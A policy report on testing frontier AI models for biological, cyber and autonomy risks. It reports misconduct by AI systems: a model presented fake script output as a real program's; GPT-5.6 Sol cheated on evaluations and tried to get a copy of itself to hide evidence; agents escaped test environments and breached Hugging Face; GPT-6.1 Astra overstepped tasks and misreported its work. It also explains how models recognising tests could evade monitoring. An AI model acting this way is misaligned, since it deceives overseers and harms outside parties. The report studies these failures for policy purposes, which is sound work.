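Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The result was a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 20% of novices would finish without AI, the central estimate with AI is 28%, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. They call the likely effect modest. An improvement at the top of the interval would not be modest. At 2.62, it would be slightly above the 2.53 that contributed to Anthropic's caution over Opus 4, though the two figures measure different things.

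There were other signs that the models helped. They seemed most useful for growing cells, where about 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But on a task that involved assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group did slightly worse. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

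### How a high score and a null trial can both be right

Zhang and colleagues ran a trial at about the same time with some of the same models, but their 57 novices worked entirely on computers. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

Here are the two trials next to two earlier ones:

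| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written work | At most mild uplift, not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | No significant difference in completion |

Although the larger laboratory trial had small numbers, a fourfold gain lies well outside its interval, so the benefit Zhang and colleagues found at the computer did not carry over in full to the laboratory.

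Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the questions in a test like the VCT in technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognise a bad answer, which can be hard. For example, when ChatGPT agent failed to install a biology program during SecureBio's tests, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn from a video than from text, which would explain the votes for YouTube.

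The trial's length probably mattered too. In eight weeks, a determined person with a search engine can find much of what a chatbot supplies in a minute, so some of the chatbot's benefit would be faster progress, with little change in how many people finish.

The participants may also have used the models badly. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and heavier users did no better at growing cells. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. An attacker who learned to use the models well might get more from them than the novices in either study did.

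*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much larger in digital analysis than in laboratory work. It adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions. *BioTIER* (2026) points to the many failures in both groups of Hong and colleagues' trial and calls for more laboratory trials.

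The trial also covered only models from mid-2025. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) reported that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks. One was designing pieces of DNA, which is close to the work that Hong and colleagues' participants got wrong with AI advice. Another was writing code for laboratory robots. If robots could do more of the physical work, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter less. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with the 2026 models, so it is hard to say how far the null result would hold for them.

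### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a digest of the company's definitions, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

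In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. It did so again for Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic can treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities, and apply the corresponding safeguards, without proving that a novice would succeed. The safeguards can inconvenience ordinary users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that Fable 5 hands a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. The VCT paper had recommended a similar restriction, keeping the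 most sensitive virology skills out of public systems.

A trial with novices can't settle whether a model has reached CB-2, because the comparison is with a handful of top specialists, so developers have to rely on expert opinion. OpenAI had experts from Signature Science, a company that specialises in national security, assess ChatGPT agent. They found that it gave no significant help with designing new and workable threats beyond what existing resources offer. A year later Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own model, with much less confidence. Gottheimer's argument for government testers with security clearances is most convincing for these assessments.

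### What to do when the evidence is unclear

A testing law would have to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. Hong and colleagues' result, four successes against five, would clear the models if a regulator had to prove that a model makes novices much more likely to succeed. The safeguards would stay in place if the developer instead had to rule out a doubling of novices' chance of success, because the interval extends to a 2.62-fold increase.

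The choice also affects how well companies test. If restrictions apply until a developer rules out danger, it has a reason to run large, careful trials, but if they apply only after someone proves danger, it does better with small, inconclusive ones.

However, a trial large enough to rule out a doubling would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the usual formula shows that a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 13.2% (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). That is more than four times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had. Their paper appeared almost six months after the last session, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 within about three months. A law would therefore have to rely mainly on cheaper tests, perhaps with an occasional large trial to check their predictions.

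Human experts averaged 22.1% on the VCT, while the human average was 40% on the 350 virology questions from SecureBio that OpenAI used, so beating the human average means different things on the two tests. Supporters of compulsory testing can use this difference to argue for common tests. A public body could maintain one set, keep the answers secret and pay for the laboratory trials that no single company has much reason to fund. It could also test the models' safeguards. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite these safeguards, although only 11% used Opus 4, the one model with ASL-3 protections.

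Sceptics can answer that the largest laboratory trial found no significant gain, and that "cannot rule it out" might justify safeguards indefinitely, because no experiment can prove that a risk is zero. Meanwhile, legitimate biologists would have to put up with blocked questions. This is a strong objection to stopping a release because of a score on a question set, but a weaker one to narrow filters and better protection of the weights, which are much less of a burden if the worry turns out to be wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI chose these safeguards in 2025, and both products went on sale.

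## Cyber: the tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Unlike the biology trials, cyber tests don't depend on what people manage to do with a model's advice. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating in its safety framework, which no earlier model had received. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released Astra broadly but restricted its strongest cyber functions.

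*That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that people disagreed about how far to believe Anthropic's account of Mythos and that governments wanted independent verification. UK AISI had early access to the model and had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with older models. The United States then set up a voluntary review of new models by executive order.

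### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

UK AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and each attempt begins with the attacker already inside. The goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). This takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

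Many earlier cyber tests were short, separate puzzles. Mythos solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could do at all before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A real attacker has to string dozens of actions together, though, and small error rates add up. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 96.3% of the time would finish about 30% of its attempts:

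0.963³² ≈ 0.30 and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60

Raising the reliability of each step by two percentage points would double the number of completed attacks.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos had finished six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three of ten. The later Mythos also finished three of ten attempts on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an industrial control system. The first version had got stuck on that simulation's ordinary IT part. Both versions had the same name, so under a law that required one test per named model, the later version could have gone untested.

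The Last Ones is easier than many real networks. It has no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way through. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, which UK AISI is now building. On the other hand, UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still making progress as it approached that limit.

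### Thousands of flaws in real software

Anthropic said that within a few weeks it had used Mythos to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The blogger brontosaurusrex (2026), in *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the oldest was a 27-year-old bug, since patched, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

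A patch is good evidence that one flaw was real, but it can't confirm Anthropic's count of thousands. Anthropic published technical details for only some of the flaws (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). There is a sensible reason for withholding the rest, since a published flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. UK AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos could find and exploit flaws by itself under controlled conditions, but they did not check Anthropic's count.

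Some early comparisons suggested that Mythos was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of the disagreement to testers who had used an earlier version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons relied on tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so the scores did not reflect the large difference in their ability to develop exploits, or working attacks on a flaw.

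Analysts also disagreed about whether anyone should have been surprised. The Frontier Model Forum argued that the ability to find real flaws had improved about as fast as earlier results suggested it would. If true, this gave governments less excuse for being unprepared. UK AISI found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 could complete substantially longer cyber tasks than the institute's own trend had predicted. The two claims use different measures, so they could both be right.

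Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it chose who would get access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to the website Anti-Abuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that some open-source developers also got access.

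### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate above or below 30%, so a statistician would give a range of rates compatible with the result. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which a model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

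| Model on The Last Ones | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

With no successes, only the upper end needs calculating. A model with success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives

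p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

The intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and finished nine of their twenty combined attempts, chance alone would give the later version six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore fairly weak evidence that the later version was better, though its success on Cooling Tower strengthens the case.

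If a law applied to any model that *can* complete the attack, one success would show that a model is covered. Mythos and GPT-5.5 would therefore both be covered, however wide their intervals. It is much harder to show that a model is not covered. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A developer that wanted to avoid the rule could test such a model only three times and have a 73% chance of seeing no success. The law would therefore have to specify the number of attempts, and probably the token budget too.

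Testers need 29 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%. A full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so the longer series would cost about $25,000. A newer model might cost more, but the series would still be far cheaper than a laboratory trial of about 700 novices, the size needed to detect a doubling in the biology trial.

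If the law applied only to models that succeed at least half the time, ten attempts would be a poor basis for deciding whether it covered a model, because the intervals for three successes and for six both contain 50%. If a regulator applied the law to any model with five or more successes, it would wrongly cover a model with a true success rate of 40% in 37% of cases and wrongly exclude one with a true rate of 60% in 17% of cases. About 100 attempts would narrow the uncertainty to roughly 10 percentage points either way.

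A success-rate rule also needs a reason for its cut-off. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, an attacker who could make ten unnoticed attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. The same model would be much less useful against a network whose defenders react to the first failure. The Last Ones has no defenders, so its results can't show which case is more realistic.

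### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company first treated a model as "High" in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had applied the same precautionary reasoning to ChatGPT agent in biology, but this time it immediately affected work inside the company, because the framework requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level.

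OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It isolated tests, improved protection of the model's weights, and monitored the model's actions and written reasoning during training. It also promised to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. Some training had already stopped because OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

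On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model can meet the definition in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help ("hardened" systems have strong protections against attack). The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

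OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used for its "High" threshold because models now scored close to the maximum. Astra scored 100% on a public set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of them in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. While working on this set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

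The best evidence came from longer tests on real products. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The specialists watched for safety problems and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal defences, so they had Astra try the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

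Irregular, a security company, tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If the challenges are treated as a random sample, the 95% intervals are about 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

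That fits poorly with a definition based on hardened targets. OpenAI gave the model a lot of time and help in its own tests, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Irregular's negative result is also limited evidence, because Astra's failure to solve any of its seven hardest challenges is compatible with a true success rate as high as 41%. Even so, OpenAI describes a full success against one browser and one operating system, which is little evidence for "many" systems.

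OpenAI withheld the products' names because their users might still be vulnerable, so most outsiders cannot check the result. The rating slowed the company down and restricted what it could sell, which is some reason to trust it, though calling a model uniquely powerful is also good advertising.

### Restricted functions and a general release

OpenAI itself judged Astra's safeguards sufficient in the same announcement in which it rated the model "Critical". It began the release two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

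Ordinary users get a version of Astra that refuses dangerous cyber requests, backed by separate filters and monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters have to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions first and add more defenders later through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters for approved defenders but leaves the model's own refusals in place. Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models for advanced security research. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with Blue access. OpenAI checks applicants'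 identities, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. From September it also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make an account harder to steal.

These controls can hinder legitimate users. Even before Astra, many security workers were complaining that AI models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might interrupt harmless work, including work unrelated to security. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also reserve cyber functions for vetted users, so off-the-shelf products can do less than the developers know their models can do.

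Tiered access gives legislators options between release and a ban. A law could require a developer to withhold certain functions from the public but let it sell the rest. It would then need rules on who counts as a defender, which Anthropic and OpenAI now decide. A small hospital's security team may need help more than a large bank's and also find it harder to pass the vetting.

### How long defenders have

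Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that defenders should get these models early. The ability that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets the software's maker find it first. There is some evidence that this works. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and reported it to Google, which fixed it. But a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. OpenAI said the same model had found more than 400 flaws in one popular operating system, and each needs a patch that users must install.

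A head start helps defenders only while attackers lack a similar model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

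The range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full attempt on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which made less progress. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, UK AISI got round the refusal by asking again a few times.

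If the same lag applied to Mythos, open models would match it between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautions that its figures do not predict this, because Mythos and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps. The next major open-weight candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to Opus 4.6's 16 five months earlier. The leading American models averaged 28.5.

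On a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in an average of 20. This is a good argument for restricting the strongest models, because the restrictions still denied attackers a capability they could not download.

But K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos first did. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.3% to 45%. A law covering any model that can complete the attack would include K3, but one with a 50% success cut-off would not. Even the stricter law, if passed in the US, would do little to contain K3, because Moonshot is outside US jurisdiction and nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them.

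## Autonomy: time horizons, agent incidents and a cancelled release

A cyber score measures what a model can do once someone gives it a target. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, although nobody had given them that target. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. By then evaluators had spent more than a year measuring how much work models can do alone, but their best-known measure was failing on the strongest models.

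### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can mark automatically. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 hours long. The model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success,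 P, from the length of the task:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Those two points give a very gentle slope (k ≈ 0.6), so the model would still have about a one-in-three chance of finishing a 40-hour task. A gentle slope also makes the 50% horizon hard to estimate precisely. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, a curve with the same slope would have put its 50% horizon at about 24 hours.

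METR has few tasks long enough to settle a difference like that, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR without a good upper bound. If a law had set a threshold of 40 hours, nobody could have determined whether Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

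The method works better for weaker models. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January and remeasured 14 models, the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. But even a precise horizon is easy to misread. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, yet the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so the horizon reflects how long a new hire would take, and someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

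### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR (2026) scored these attempts:

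| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The usual rule of counting these attempts as failures makes sense because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the work, but it understates ability if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes gives a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, but this surely overstates the model's programming ability.

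METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats. A law with a time-horizon threshold would therefore need to fix the scoring rule and the instructions in advance, or a developer could choose the ones that gave a more convenient number.

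METR published newer measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse on the tasks that require judgement. They produced no useful AI evaluations, in the view of METR's staff, when asked to design new ones, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

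Results from real work are also less dramatic than the time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If these were METR's tasks, the 50% horizon would be around three hours, far below METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as proof that the charts badly overstate what AI can do, because they rely on well-defined tasks that can be graded automatically.

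He is probably right about research. His argument is less reassuring about agents doing damage. Breaking into a computer is much like METR's tidy tasks, because the attempt either works or fails and the agent finds out at once.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use, for example by staying within its instructions or hiding an ability. METR saw Sol show substantial awareness of its situation and reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had told METR that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

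Suppose the invented model M oversteps its instructions in 8% of ordinary jobs, and testers give it 100 trial jobs. If M can't tell trials from real work, the chance that the testers see no violation is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose M recognises 90% of the trials and behaves perfectly in those. It will overstep in only 0.8% of trials, and the chance of a clean record becomes

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

More trials would eventually expose this version of M, but no number would expose one that recognised every trial.

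METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on its written reasoning in a way that might teach it to hide its intentions. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to evade the monitoring. A good result would therefore not be enough to show that a developer had fixed the problem. METR's solution is deep access to the company's internal systems, which testers don't get in a conventional evaluation before release.

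### What happened in 2026

Over a weekend in July, OpenAI's agents left the environment where OpenAI was testing their cyber skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents took tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

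OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and traced the attack mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. METR investigated separately and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation had joined the attack.

In July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the answers to a benchmark. METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Either explanation resembles the cheating METR had recorded in June, except that this time the agents went through another company's computers. Nobody has produced evidence that they set out to harm Hugging Face.

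OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Its models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. This weakens METR's reason for taking comfort in OpenAI's monitoring, because detecting problems helps only if someone acts on them.

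Anthropic's three breaches also happened during evaluations, which Anthropic had misconfigured. The breaches dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. It later halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These accidents create a problem for supporters of mandatory testing, because they happened during the kind of testing that a law would require. A law that required more tests of capable models with weakened safeguards, but set no standard for containing the models, could well cause more break-ins.

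UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 agent runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a company that started a thousand such runs a day could expect unsanctioned actions in about 80 of them. The affected runs averaged nearly two such actions each, so an agent that has overstepped once may be more likely to do so again, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The results can both be true because the two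 tests put the model in different situations. A legislator who saw only OpenAI's result would have a much more favourable view of Astra than one who saw both.

In another failure, during training on 20 September, an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

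### Testing before internal use

Most proposals for mandatory testing would have applied only from public release. A test at that point would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI used the model mainly responsible only internally. The agent that reached the chatbot in September was still in training. Both caused trouble outside the company before the public could use them.

Ordinary internal use may matter even more over time, because companies now use unreleased models to build the next ones. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, although this came from informal polls and interviews. METR's best guess was that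 Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the increase, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

The same article argues that as model generations come faster, there is less time to check each model before it helps build the next one. An unreleased model with a hidden tendency to cheat might write code or run experiments for the next model months before a pre-release test was due. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a test of the final product would be a poor way to discover it, since the testers would see only the last model in the series.

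Outsiders would also find it hard to check for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In the June evaluation, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warned the public not to treat its work as robust oversight. The embedded evaluators that both companies have since promised would have no legal right to stay.

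Part of the case against testing models before internal use is the delay, and companies would oppose a rule that imposed one. A time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and takes METR at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check suspected cheating by hand. If Anthropic had waited two weeks before using each of its three new models, it would have lost six weeks of their use in about four months, though its staff could have kept using older models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

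It is also hard to say when the test should happen. Internal use can grow from one engineer trying an unfinished version to thousands of agents, with no obvious starting point. Retesting after every change would be even less practical during training than after release, but a single test at the end of training would miss failures like the one in September. No rule can require testing before a model does anything, because testing a model means running it.

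Legislators could avoid some of this by tying duties to which systems a model can reach. Before an unreleased model ran code on any system with a possible route to the internet, the developer would have to show that its isolation worked and that somebody could stop the run quickly. An inspector could check this during training without anyone first agreeing on a time horizon. Full capability tests could then wait for a few fixed points, such as the end of a major training run. This rule might have shortened the two and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown in September, though it would not have been foolproof, since OpenAI thought that agent was already offline.

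### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It had intended the model to handle longer jobs with less supervision in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. OpenAI had restricted the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its cyber abilities, but it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 because of the model's behaviour.

OpenAI seems to have cancelled the release mainly because, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain also said that the model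 had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the press reports did not identify. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell where OpenAI had set the bar or how far below it the model fell.

GPT-6.1 was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult, and this improvement may have contributed to the problem. According to Mint, OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that keeps going when its first approach fails, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also persistent.

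OpenAI made the decision itself. Jain explained it publicly, but the reports do not name the person or committee responsible. Defenders of voluntary testing can fairly cite it as a case where a company ran tests, disliked the results and gave up a planned launch. But the decision followed a summer of security failures and came a few days after OpenAI had suspended work on its most powerful models, when a release would have been unusually awkward. It is hard to know whether the company would have made the same choice at a calmer time.

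The case also makes a testing law harder to draft. A statute that required tests only for biological, cyber and autonomous *capabilities* might not have required the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, which measured whether the model respected limits and told the truth about its work. Its greater persistence could even have counted as progress on capability tests.

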